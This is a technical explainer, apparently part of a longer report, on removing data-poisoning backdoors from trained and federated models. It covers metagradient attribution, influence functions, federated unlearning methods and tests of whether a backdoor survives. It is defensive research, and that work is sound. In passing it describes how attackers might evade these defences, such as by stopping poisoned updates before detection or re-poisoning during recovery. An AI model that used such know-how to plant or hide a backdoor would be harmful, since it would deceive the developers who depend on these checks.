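Suppose a model consists of one number, the weighted average of its training data. A contributor supplied a share $p$ of the data. That share averages 5 and the honest data average 0, so the trained model is $5p$. Retraining without the contributor's data gives 0.

The derivative of a weighted average with respect to the weight of example $x_j$ is $(x_j - 5p)/n$. The contributor has $pn$ examples, and their derivatives add up to $p(5 - 5p) = 5p(1-p)$. The first-order estimate of the cleaned model is therefore

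$$5p - 5p(1-p) = 5p^2$$

| Contributor's share $p$ | Trained model | First-order estimate | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |

The estimate leaves a fraction of the damage equal to the contributor's share, $p$. It removes nine tenths of the shift when $p = 0.1$, but only half when $p = 0.5$. The error arises because the estimate uses only the slope at the contributor's full weight. The slope gets steeper as that weight falls, because the honest data make up more of what is left. With $p = 0.5$, the model moves at a rate of 1.25 per unit of weight at full weight and 5 at zero weight.

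### Differentiating through a training run

For a neural network, the backward pass has to undo thousands of training steps in order. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that does this exactly. It treats training as a chain of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, where a state contains the parameters and anything else the optimiser needs to continue. It works as follows:

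1. Train the model and calculate how the measured output depends on the final state $s_T$.
2. Load the state before the last step and the batch used in that step. Calculate how the weights of the examples in the batch affected the output through this step, and store the result.
3. Calculate how the output depends on the earlier state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier training step, back to the beginning.
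5. Add up the stored results for each example.

In a simple two-step run, a one-number model starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway towards one example. The first example is 4, which moves the model to 2, and the second is 6, which moves it to 4. The backward pass begins with the second step, which moved the model by 2, so the second example's derivative is 2. The first step also moved the model by 2, but the second step halved the effect of any earlier change, so the first example's derivative is 1.

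Removing the first example should therefore give 4 − 1 = 3, and removing the second should give 4 − 2 = 2. Retraining confirms both. The estimate for removing both examples is 4 − 3 = 1, but the actual result is 0, because a model with no data stays where it started. Each derivative measures one example's effect while the other is present, so adding them leaves out the interaction between the two.

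REPLAY's main contribution is to make the reverse order practical. Saving every state would take too much space, and recalculating each one from the beginning would take too much time. In a run of 1,000 steps, REPLAY saves every hundredth state on the first pass. It then reruns the last 100 steps, saving every tenth state, and reruns the last ten, saving every state. After differentiating through those ten steps, it deletes their states, recomputes the previous ten, and continues this way back to the start. It holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000 and runs each step about four times, counting the differentiation.

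The common optimiser Adam stores two extra numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, a state of a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes up about 84 gigabytes. Thirty states take up about 2.5 terabytes, while 1,000 would take up 84 terabytes. The reruns must reproduce the original states, so the developer has to record the batch order and make training deterministic.

### How well MAGIC predicts random removals

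MAGIC applies REPLAY to example weights and uses the first-order formula to predict the effect of removing examples. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained without each one, and compared the actual losses on test examples with the predicted ones. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions order the retrained models correctly by loss and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

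With a random 1% of the data removed, the correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the true losses averaged 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier method scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and none did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, which matters more than correlation to a developer deciding whether a removal would stop an attack.

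The estimates became less accurate as the share removed approached 20%, as expected from a straight-line approximation. Where the decline starts depends on the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test by removing random subsets of 1% and 5%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the correlation fell from 0.91 at 1% to 0.78 at 5%. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it stayed above 0.99 at both sizes.

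One backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each measured output requires a separate pass. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, each pass took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Training has to be smooth

The method requires $f$ to change gradually with the weights. If reducing a weight by 0.01 raises an output but reducing it by 0.02 sharply lowers that output, the slope at the starting point doesn't help estimate the effect of reducing the weight to zero. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients of standard training procedures were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

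A developer can measure smoothness by training three models: one normally, one with a small change, and one with that change applied twice. Training is smooth if the second application moves the parameters in the same direction as the first. Widening a CIFAR-10 classifier, scaling down its final output and normalising the signals in each layer before the nonlinear operation instead of after it made training smoother and reduced accuracy only slightly. But a developer has to make these changes before training, so a poisoned model trained in the standard way may be unsuitable for the analysis.

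Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simple workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The metagradients then don't account for the data used in those steps, so if a contributor's poison appeared there, the calculation leaves out part of its effect.

Metagradients are harder to use on long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. During the backward pass through its 30,518 steps, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% over that many steps multiplies a number by more than $10^{52}$, but the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold is about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the metagradient during the backward pass kept all the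 scores finite, but they were nearly useless because their correlation with actual retraining was only 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another.

The same calculation worked over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows of 100 steps each. With the smaller model, windows of 400 steps gave a correlation of −0.08, but those windows also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) also identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the two factors that govern the approximation error in other first-order methods that follow the training run.

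The successful tests of metagradients through full training runs used either a small image classifier or fine-tuning of an existing model. The fine-tuning tests are relevant here because crowdworkers' data often reaches a language model that way. But the 2026 results give little reason to trust a metagradient through the whole run when the poison is in web text used to train a model from scratch.

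Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a run with a different seed, where correlations were at most 0.09. A high score for one document may therefore be due to chance in that run. Patterns across families of data did recur, which is encouraging for a defence based on scoring contributors rather than documents.

### Sharing the cost between outputs

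At three to five training runs per output, 500 outputs would take 1,500 to 2,500 runs. Chen and colleagues reduce this number by measuring weighted mixes of outputs, each of which takes only one backward pass because differentiation is linear. They treat the effects of all examples on all outputs as one large matrix and estimate each output's row from a small number of these measurements. Every backward pass comes with a forward pass, which shows how closely each output's row matches the new measurement.

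Their two algorithms differ in how they choose the mixes. MAGE tries to reconstruct the matrix as a whole, so outputs with large effects dominate. SPELL gives every output equal importance, which is better for predicting what a removal would do to each one. These are the average correlations for 500 outputs when 1% of the data is removed at random:

| Model | Backward passes | MAGE | SPELL | Measuring single outputs only | MAGIC, with 500 passes |
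|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 100 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Story model | 50 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.995 |
| Story model | 100 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.995 |

SPELL is clearly better than using the same number of passes on single outputs, but with a tenth of MAGIC's passes it achieves less than 40% of MAGIC's correlation. That correlation could be enough to decide which contributors to examine first, but it is probably too weak to justify removing one.

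A developer investigating a backdoor may not need either algorithm. If someone has collected 50 inputs that trigger the backdoor, the average loss on them is a single output, so one backward pass estimates every contributor's effect on it. If there is only one suspect, a single forward pass estimates that contributor's effect on any number of outputs.

### A contributor is not a random sample

Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated MAGIC by removing random examples, but a poisoner's sub-dataset is coherent and chosen to have a particular effect. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested removing such a sub-dataset. If a training set contains 1,000 poisoned examples, removing a random 1% of the data takes out about ten of them. The backdoor would probably survive in every retrained model, so even perfect predictions in such a test would not show whether the method can predict what happens when the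 backdoor disappears.

The best evidence on coherent groups is older and concerns simpler models. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied influence functions, which are the same first-order derivatives in a form suited to models trained to the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. For such models, a formula gives the derivatives from the final parameters, without going back through training. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on backdoored neural networks, where the formula is only approximate, and found them slow and inaccurate.

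For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They made most groups coherent, for instance by choosing examples with similar features. They then retrained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, without each group. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a wide margin.

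They also predicted how removing each crowdworker's examples from a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs would change the model's overall test loss. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. This suggests that first-order estimates can rank ordinary contributors reasonably well, at least for a simple model, but none of these workers was trying to plant a backdoor.

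Koh and colleagues constructed groups whose predicted effect had the wrong sign, which shows that the correlation is not guaranteed in general. They also analysed the removal of many copies of one example and found that the prediction understates the effect most when the remaining data contain little that resembles that example. A backdoor creates this situation, because the trigger appears only in the attacker's data.

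The problem is easy to see in a linear model with one parameter, $\theta$, for the trigger. Suppose 100 poisoned examples teach the model to output 1 when the trigger is present. Nobody else's data contain the trigger, and a mild penalty pulls $\theta$ towards 0. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^2$$

which gives $\theta = 100/101 = 0.990$. Removing the attacker leaves only the penalty, so the exact answer is 0. The first-order estimate is $(100/101)^2 = 0.980$, and almost the whole backdoor remains.

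As with the average, the estimate leaves a fraction $p$ of the damage. But here $p$ is 100/101, even if the attacker supplied only 0.1% of the training set, because $p$ is the attacker's share of whatever determines the backdoor, not their share of all the data. The estimate has the same weakness when a model is trained in steps. Once the model has thoroughly learned a trigger, slightly less poison would make almost no difference, so the derivative is close to zero. For the same reason, adding the estimates for two contributors who mask each other doesn't give the effect of removing both.

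### Corrections for large groups

A Newton step corrects this error in both small examples. It divides the removed data's push by the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, whereas an influence function uses the curvature on all the data. For the average, this multiplies the correction by $1/(1-p)$, and the result is exactly 0. For the trigger, the factor is 101. The step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, and Koh and colleagues found it very accurate for most of their logistic regression models. However, each contributor requires a separate calculation with a different curvature. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) takes a related approach, adding a second-order term to find the most influential group.

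For neural networks, *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes keeping many higher-order terms. Gunn argues that first-order methods can be inaccurate when many closely related examples are removed, and that more computation cannot reduce their error. Gunn's method runs forward passes in random directions during training and stores the results, so the developer can later choose both the data to remove and the output to predict. The prediction error can be made as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Gunn calls this condition stability and found that it held in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

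For the average with $p = 0.5$, an estimate of order $s$ has an error of $5p^{s+1}$, which falls from 1.25 at first order to 0.63 at second and 0.31 at third. For the trigger, the corresponding value is $(100/101)^{s+1}$, so the estimate does not fall below 0.1 until order 231. The stability condition may therefore fail for a thoroughly learned backdoor, although the microgpt experiments do not settle this.

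Lee and colleagues come closest to removing a coherent source from a neural network with metagradients. One of the four families in their arithmetic data consisted of worked examples. Individual blocks in that family often had strongly positive or negative scores, but the average was close to zero, so summing the scores would have predicted that removing the family would change little. When the researchers trained the model further without the worked examples, it solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The comparison is not exact, because the scores covered 100 steps and the deletion lasted for eight passes through the data. Still, it shows that summing scores over examples can miss a source on which a skill depends.

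### From an estimate to a cleaned model

Some methods apply the estimated change directly to the parameters. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) does this for language models by approximating the network as linear near its trained parameters. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses an influence function to remove a client's contribution from a federated model. The update took 4.34 seconds, compared with about 31 minutes for retraining, but it reduced the backdoor's success rate on target inputs only from 84.35% to 71.37%, while retraining reduced it to 9.64%.

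That experiment may not be a fair test of influence functions. The method limits the size of the update, and the printed formula subtracts the correction that Koh and colleagues add. With the printed sign, the update would move the parameters towards the removed data instead of away from it.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use metagradients to choose a weight for each training example. They start with equal weights, measure how each weight affects the loss on a small trusted set, adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and repeat. They then train the final model with the chosen weights, so it does not have the error of a straight-line extrapolation.

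They tested this on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers according to human preferences. With 155,577 comparisons from the public and a trusted set of 6,796 on science, mathematics and coding, the learned weights reduced the loss on separate test data by 15%, to 0.578. The loss was 0.619 with the best method that simply kept the highest-scoring examples. To save computation, they divided training into up to 20 segments and adjusted the weights after each one. They also learned weights with a small model and used them to train a much larger one.

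A defence could give each contributor a single weight, whose derivative is the sum of the derivatives for that contributor's examples. Reducing an attacker's weight almost to zero may not remove a backdoor, since a small amount of poison can sustain one. The developer should therefore set a confirmed attacker's weight to exactly zero. The trusted set also has to include inputs with the trigger, as in the leave-one-out test.

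The costs suggest where metagradients can help. The table counts approximate training runs for a model with 1,000 equal contributors, after the original run:

| Task | By retraining | With metagradients |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate every contributor's effect on one output | 1,000 | 3 to 5 |
| Estimate one contributor's effect on 500 outputs | 1 | At least 1, with a forward pass |
| Produce a model without one known contributor | 1, exact | At least 1, approximate |

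A developer with many suspected contributors and one observed failure could use a backward pass to rank the suspects, saving hundreds of training runs. Once only one suspect remains, exact retraining takes no more compute than a new forward pass and removes that contributor's data completely.

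## Recovering a federated model from stored client updates

In federated learning, retraining without a malicious client requires all the other clients to take part again, and some may be slow, offline or gone. Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025) say in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* that full retraining is often unfeasible when client turnover is high. But if the server kept the updates that clients sent during the original run, it can use them to rebuild the model with much less work from the clients.

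### Why subtracting the attacker's updates fails

The obvious way to use the stored updates is to subtract the attacker's. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0. Three honest clients have data that favour 0, and an attacker wants 8. In each round, every client sends an update that would move the model halfway to that client's value, and the server applies the average of the four updates.

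| Round | Model at the start | Each honest update | Attacker's update | Model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 3.25 | 1.75 |

Without the attacker, the model would have stayed at 0. The attacker's updates added (4 + 3.5 + 3.25) / 4 = 2.69 to the model, and subtracting that from 1.75 gives −0.94. Starting again from 0 and replaying only the honest updates gives 0 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25. Both results are too low because the honest updates in rounds 2 and 3 corrected for the attack, and both methods keep those corrections. The error grows with the length of training. After 20 rounds, subtraction gives about −13.5 and replay about −18.

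Experiments with neural networks confirm that replay works badly. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, replayed the remaining clients' stored updates for a CIFAR-10 image classifier and got 40.8% accuracy, compared with about 57% for retraining. In a test with more rounds, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *FedRecover* that replayed models did little better than random guessing.

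### FedEraser's calibrated updates

Liu and colleagues' own method, FedEraser, was the first designed to remove a client from a federated model. During training, the server saves every client's update at regular intervals, for example every second round. To remove a client, it starts from the initial model and goes through the saved rounds in order. In each one, the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model and send a new update $\hat U$. The server keeps the direction of the new update but gives it the length of the old one, $U$:

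$$\tilde U = \lVert U \rVert\, \frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U \rVert}$$

If the old update was (3, 4), which has length 5, and the new one is (0, 2), the server applies (0, 5), which has the new direction and the old length. A few passes over the local data are enough to find a direction, and using the old length makes up for the training that was skipped. With half the usual local training in half the rounds, recovery should be four times as fast as retraining. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 3.4 to 4.8 times on four datasets, and test accuracy differed from that of retraining by 0.61% on average.

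FedEraser still takes the lengths of its updates from the poisoned run, in which honest updates may have been large because they were correcting for the attacker. Liu and colleagues tested removing ordinary clients, not attackers. It also needs the remaining clients to take part in every saved round, and *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) criticises FedEraser and similar methods for the computation and coordination this requires.

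### Estimating updates instead of requesting them

FedRecover, published in 2022, avoids most of that work by having the server estimate what each client would have sent. The server must have saved the global model $\bar w_t$ from every round $t$ of the original run, and the update $\bar g_t^i$ from each client $i$. An update is the gradient of the client's loss. The server multiplies this gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the model.

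After removing the attackers, the server starts a new run from the initial model. In round $t$ of this run, the recovered model is $\hat w_t$, and the server estimates client $i$'s update as

$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

The first term is the client's old update, and the second corrects for the client having computed it on a different, poisoned model. $\tilde H_t^i$ estimates the curvature of the client's loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the model changes. The formula would be exact if $\tilde H_t^i$ were the average curvature on the straight line between the two models.

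In the example with three honest clients, a client with preferred value $c$ has loss $\tfrac12(\theta - c)^2$, so its gradient is $\theta - c$ and the curvature is 1. In round 3, each honest client's stored gradient is 1.5, computed when the poisoned model was at 1.5. The recovered model is at 0. The estimated gradient is therefore 1.5 + 1 × (0 − 1.5) = 0, which is what the client would have sent.

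For a real network, the server has to estimate the curvature from rounds in which it has both an old update and an exact new one. If the recovered model differed from the old model by 0.2 in such a round and the client's gradients differed by 0.6, the curvature is about 3. If the models differ by 0.5 in a later round, the server adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the old update. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, extends this calculation to many parameters without writing out the full matrix of curvatures. Cao and colleagues gave it data from the two most recent rounds with exact updates.

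### Four corrections

The errors in these estimates add up over hundreds of rounds. FedRecover therefore requests exact updates from the clients in four situations:

1. **Warm-up.** All remaining clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, which gives the server its first estimates of curvature.
2. **Periodic correction.** They do so again in every tenth round, and the server refreshes the curvature estimates.
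3. **Abnormality fixing.** If any number in a client's estimated update is unusually large, that client computes the exact update. The server sets the threshold from the old updates, so that in any round at most one in a million of their values would exceed it.
4. **Final tuning.** All remaining clients compute exact updates in the last five rounds.

In a run of 2,000 rounds, warm-up, periodic correction and final tuning take up about 222 rounds, so each client does roughly 89% less work than it would in retraining. Abnormality fixing adds a little work.

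Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, shopping records and motion data from smartphones, with three aggregation rules. In one experiment on the digits, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked on 100% of target inputs. FedRecover and retraining both reduced this to 1%, with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients on average.

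They also left out one correction at a time when recovering from an attack that lowers general accuracy. These are the resulting test errors, in per cent:

| Version | Digits | Shopping records |
|---|---|---|
| Without periodic correction | 37 | 35 |
| Without abnormality fixing | 26 | 14 |
| Without final tuning | 9 | 18 |
| Complete FedRecover | 7 | 13 |

The estimates matter too. When the server used only the exact rounds and skipped the estimated ones, the error on the digits was 61%.

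The 88% saving depends on comparing FedRecover with retraining in which each client processes one small batch of data per round. Retraining needs fewer rounds if clients do more work in each. With 50 batches per round, retraining took 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much client computation. FedRecover therefore suits phones and sensors better than hospital servers, which can easily do more work per round.

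### Recovery after imperfect detection

FedRecover takes its list of attackers from a separate detector, which may make mistakes. Cao and colleagues varied the share of attackers missed and the share of honest clients wrongly removed, using the attack on general accuracy. FedRecover's test error stayed almost the same as that of retraining with the same list, except under plain averaging when the detector missed at least 40% of the attackers. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, a miss rate that high leaves eight or more in the new run.

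This shows that FedRecover adds little error of its own, but retraining can also produce a poisoned model if some attackers go undetected. They can attack again whenever the server requests exact updates. The backdoor's success rate stayed low with a more robust aggregation rule that discards extreme values, even when the undetected attackers enlarged their updates to make up for the attackers that were removed.

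### What the proof assumes

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the retrained model $w_t$. With learning rate $\eta$ and $\rho = \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu}$, it is

$$\lVert \hat w_t - w_t \rVert \le \rho^{\,t}\, \lVert \hat w_0 - w_0 \rVert + \frac{1 - \rho^{\,t}}{1 - \rho}\,\eta M$$

Here $M$ is the largest error in any estimated update, and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. The first term is zero if both runs start from the same model. When the learning rate is small, the second term grows towards a limit of about $2M/\mu$. If $M$ is 0.01 and $\mu$ is 0.1, the two models end up at most about 0.2 apart. If the estimates are exact, the recovered model converges to the retrained one.

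The proof requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, so that $\mu$ is above zero. It also assumes plain averaging, no abnormality fixing and a detector that has found every attacker. A neural network's loss is usually flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the bound doesn't apply to the networks in the experiments. The evidence that FedRecover works on those networks is empirical.

### The cost of keeping the history

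FedRecover needed at most 200 gigabytes of extra storage in these experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds of training ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Larger models need much more storage. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, the updates of 100 clients over 1,000 rounds would take up 400 terabytes.

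The archive is also a privacy risk, because someone who broke into the server could try to reconstruct clients' data from their updates. It goes out of date after the first removal, too. *Update Selective Parameters* (2024) warns that methods based on cached updates become much less effective as removal requests accumulate, since the cache still records the original run. If further removals are expected, the server would have to save the recovered run as its new history, including updates it only estimated.

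### FedUP: pruning the disputed weights

More recent methods reduce storage and client work by starting from the poisoned model instead of rebuilding it. FedUP, which Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) introduced in *FedUP*, needs only the models that clients sent in the last round, along with the global model they started from. It works as follows:

1. Average the models from the honest clients, and separately average those from the detected attackers.
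2. For each weight, square the difference between the two averages and multiply it by the size of that weight in the global model.
3. In each fully connected or convolutional layer of the honest average, set the weights with the highest scores to zero.
4. Have the honest clients train the result for a few rounds to restore its accuracy.

A weight scores highly if the attackers and honest clients disagree about it and it has a strong influence on the output. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.5 and the global weight is 0.6, the score is 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.096. The same disagreement over a weight of 0.01 scores only 0.0016. (The printed pseudocode multiplies by the signed weight, which would rank large negative weights last. The absolute value fits the description in the text.)

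Romandini and colleagues pruned about 10% of the weights when clients had similar data. They pruned only 3–6% when the data differed between clients, because pruning then removes more of what the model learned from honest clients. They tested a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 5 to 20 clients, of whom 30–45% were malicious. FedUP reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73–93% to 2–5%, compared with 1–4% for retraining. With FedUP, test accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining. FedUP also worked against false labels on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, with one to four recovery rounds.

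When Romandini and colleagues excluded the attackers and continued training without pruning, some of the backdoor remained after ten rounds. NoT, a method that reverses the sign of weights in the first layer, removed the backdoor, but the model took 5 to 20 rounds to recover. In a separate test with no attack, FedUP removed an ordinary client's contribution with three recovery rounds and 2.7 megabytes of storage, while FedEraser needed 20 rounds and 54 megabytes.

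These results may be somewhat favourable, because the tables use the best pruning percentage for each setting. A developer facing a real attack might not be able to measure the backdoor to choose that percentage. However, Romandini and colleagues report that slightly higher or lower percentages made little difference.

A more serious limitation is that the attackers were still sending poisoned updates in the round that FedUP analysed. An attacker who planted a backdoor and then sent honest updates would leave few differences for FedUP to detect. FedUP also requires an honest majority.

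### FAUN: reversing a short window of updates

FAUN, from *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), looks slightly further back. The server keeps the last ten updates from each client and, after detection, averages those of each attacker to get a typical harmful direction $\bar g^i$. It then uses a small set of clean examples to make that direction worse. In 30 small steps, it searches for the change $\delta^i$, of limited length, that would most increase the loss on the clean examples:

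$$\delta^i = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(\hat w - \bar g^i - \delta\big)$$

The server averages $\bar g^i + \delta^i$ over the attackers and moves the model in the opposite direction for ten rounds while the honest clients continue training, followed by another 40 rounds of ordinary training. However, the printed update rule subtracts the combined direction, which would move the model towards the point where the loss is highest. The server would have to add the combined direction to reverse the attack as the text describes.

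Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN on digits, CIFAR-10 and AG News, a collection of news texts. On CIFAR-10, FAUN reduced the backdoor's success rate from 88.2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.2% after retraining. On AG News, it reduced the rate from 44.2% to 2.7%, compared with 0.7% after retraining. In both cases, accuracy on clean data was within 0.1 percentage points of the retrained model's.

They also compared recovery methods on the digits, with six attackers among 20 clients. Crab extends FedEraser and uses only selected rounds and clients.

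| Method | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy on clean data (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 99.8 | 97.8 | – |
| FAUN | 0.5 | 97.3 | 124 |
| Crab | 0.8 | 93.7 | 338 |
| Retraining | 0.3 | 97.8 | 406 |
| FedEraser | 1.1 | 91.8 | 490 |
| FedRecover | 0.5 | 90.4 | 744 |

FedEraser and FedRecover were both slower and less accurate than retraining here, contrary to the results in the papers that introduced them. For FedRecover, part of the reason may be that clients trained for five passes over their data in each round, while its formula assumes that each update is a gradient at a single point. The server's calculations also take time, and the 88% saving in Cao and colleagues' tests counted only the clients' work.

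Most of FAUN's advantage comes from running 50 rounds instead of 200. At the speed of the retraining run, 50 rounds would take about 102 seconds, leaving about 22 seconds for the search. FAUN's main extra requirement is the clean dataset. Cao and colleagues found that a server could repair a poisoned model nearly as well as FedRecover just by training it further on about 1,000 clean digits. The repair worked much less well when the clean data had a different mix of digits from the clients' data.

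### HF-KCU: estimating the client's influence

HF-KCU, the influence-function method of Mahdavi and colleagues, needs no stored updates or further training. It estimates how the final parameters would change if one client's data were removed by solving $Hv = g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that data and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries. HF-KCU avoids constructing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds an approximate solution using only repeated products of $H$ with a vector. Ten repetitions take about as much computation as 20 gradients.

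Its main test removed an ordinary client with about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data. HF-KCU was 47.75 times as fast as retraining and reached 71.16% accuracy, against 70.79% for the retrained model. But the original model scored 71.76%, so leaving it unchanged would also have come within a percentage point of retraining. The backdoor test described earlier is much more informative, because most of the backdoor survived HF-KCU but not retraining.

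HF-KCU is also poorly suited to removing malicious clients because the client being removed does the calculation. Only that client has the data needed for $g$, and the method also uses its data for $H$. An attacker could refuse to do the calculation or send a false result. Mahdavi and colleagues' analysis covers errors of limited size, but not an attacker who designs a response to defeat the removal.

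### Comparing the methods

The storage figures below are for 100 clients, 1,000 rounds and a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each. FAUN's figure includes every client because any client's updates may be needed later. The backdoor results come from different experiments, so each is best compared with the retraining result in the same row.

| Method | Storage | Work for the remaining clients | Test data | Backdoor success before and after (%) | After retraining (%) |
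|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | 200 TB | Short training in every saved round | Digits | 99.8 → 1.1 | 0.3 |
| FedRecover | About 400 TB | About 12% of the original rounds | Digits | 100 → 1 | 1 |
| FedUP | About 0.4 TB | 1 to 3 rounds | CIFAR-10 | 73–93 → 2–5 | 1–4 |
| FAUN | 4 TB | 50 rounds | CIFAR-10 | 88.2 → 1.3 | 0.2 |
| HF-KCU | 4 GB | None | CIFAR-10 | 84.35 → 71.37 | 9.64 |

FedEraser and FedRecover start from a model that the attacker never influenced and try to reproduce the result of retraining. FedUP and FAUN keep the poisoned model and try to remove the attacker's influence from it, so they depend on recent updates revealing the attack. They are therefore weaker against an attacker who stopped long before detection, although they need only about a hundredth or a thousandth of FedRecover's storage.

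A server with enough storage could use both approaches. Mahdavi and colleagues propose HF-KCU as a first response, followed by retraining. On these results, FedUP would be a better first step because it removes nearly all of the backdoor within a few rounds. FedRecover could then rebuild the model from its clean starting point. But all the methods in the table except HF-KCU require each update to be linked to the client that sent it, and Balordi and colleagues note that a federated server may not have access to individual updates.

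## Testing whether the poison is gone

After approximate unlearning, the developer has to test whether the changes to the poisoned model removed the poison's effects. Testing is worthwhile after exact retraining too, because the developer may have missed a second attacker.

### What a test has to measure

The attack success rate should come from inputs that the model did not train on. A low rate does not show that the model labels those inputs correctly. Suppose a poisoned model gives the attacker's label to 950 of 1,000 images with the trigger. After unlearning, it gives that label to only 20, but it makes other mistakes and classifies only 500 of the images correctly, while a retrained model gets 900 right. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* therefore measures accuracy against the true labels, separately for the inputs that the attack affects and for all other inputs.

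The target for each figure is the retrained model's result, which is rarely perfect, as the HF-KCU experiment showed.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a set of tests for 23 removal methods, also measures the distance between the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models. This distance is hard to interpret. Two models retrained with different random seeds can be far apart although neither has seen the poison, and a model can be very close to a retrained one and still have the backdoor. For example, suppose both models output $ax_1 + bx_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the unlearned model has the same $a$ as the retrained model but a different $b$, the two agree on every input without the trigger and differ on every input with it. Comparing outputs on well-chosen inputs is usually more informative than comparing parameters.

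Researchers can retrain a model for comparison because their models are small. A developer who chose unlearning to avoid retraining will not have a retrained model to compare against, but can test the removal method on a smaller model trained on the same data.

### Why a privacy test can pass

Researchers developed most unlearning methods for privacy and usually test them with a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a particular example was in the training data. The simplest version flags an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. After perfect removal, the attack should flag removed examples no more often than examples that were never in the training data.

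This test can miss a backdoor because a backdoor is a general rule and the test detects traces of individual examples. A model that has learned to classify any image with a white patch as a bird has a low loss on the attacker's training images and on new images with the same patch and label. The losses on the two groups are similar, so the test detects nothing even though the backdoor remains.

The test may also be too weak to detect anything. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues set the threshold of the standard test so that it wrongly identified 1% of unseen examples as training data. At that threshold, the test did little better than guessing even on a model from which they had removed nothing, so a developer who had done no unlearning would have passed.

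### A poison designed for testing

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive test. Before training, they add random noise $\xi_z$ to a small share of the images and keep a record of it. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ and barely affects accuracy, but training leaves a faint trace of it in the model. To look for the trace, they take the original image without the noise and calculate $g_z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels. The score is

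$$I_z = \frac{g_z \cdot \xi_z}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_z \rVert}$$

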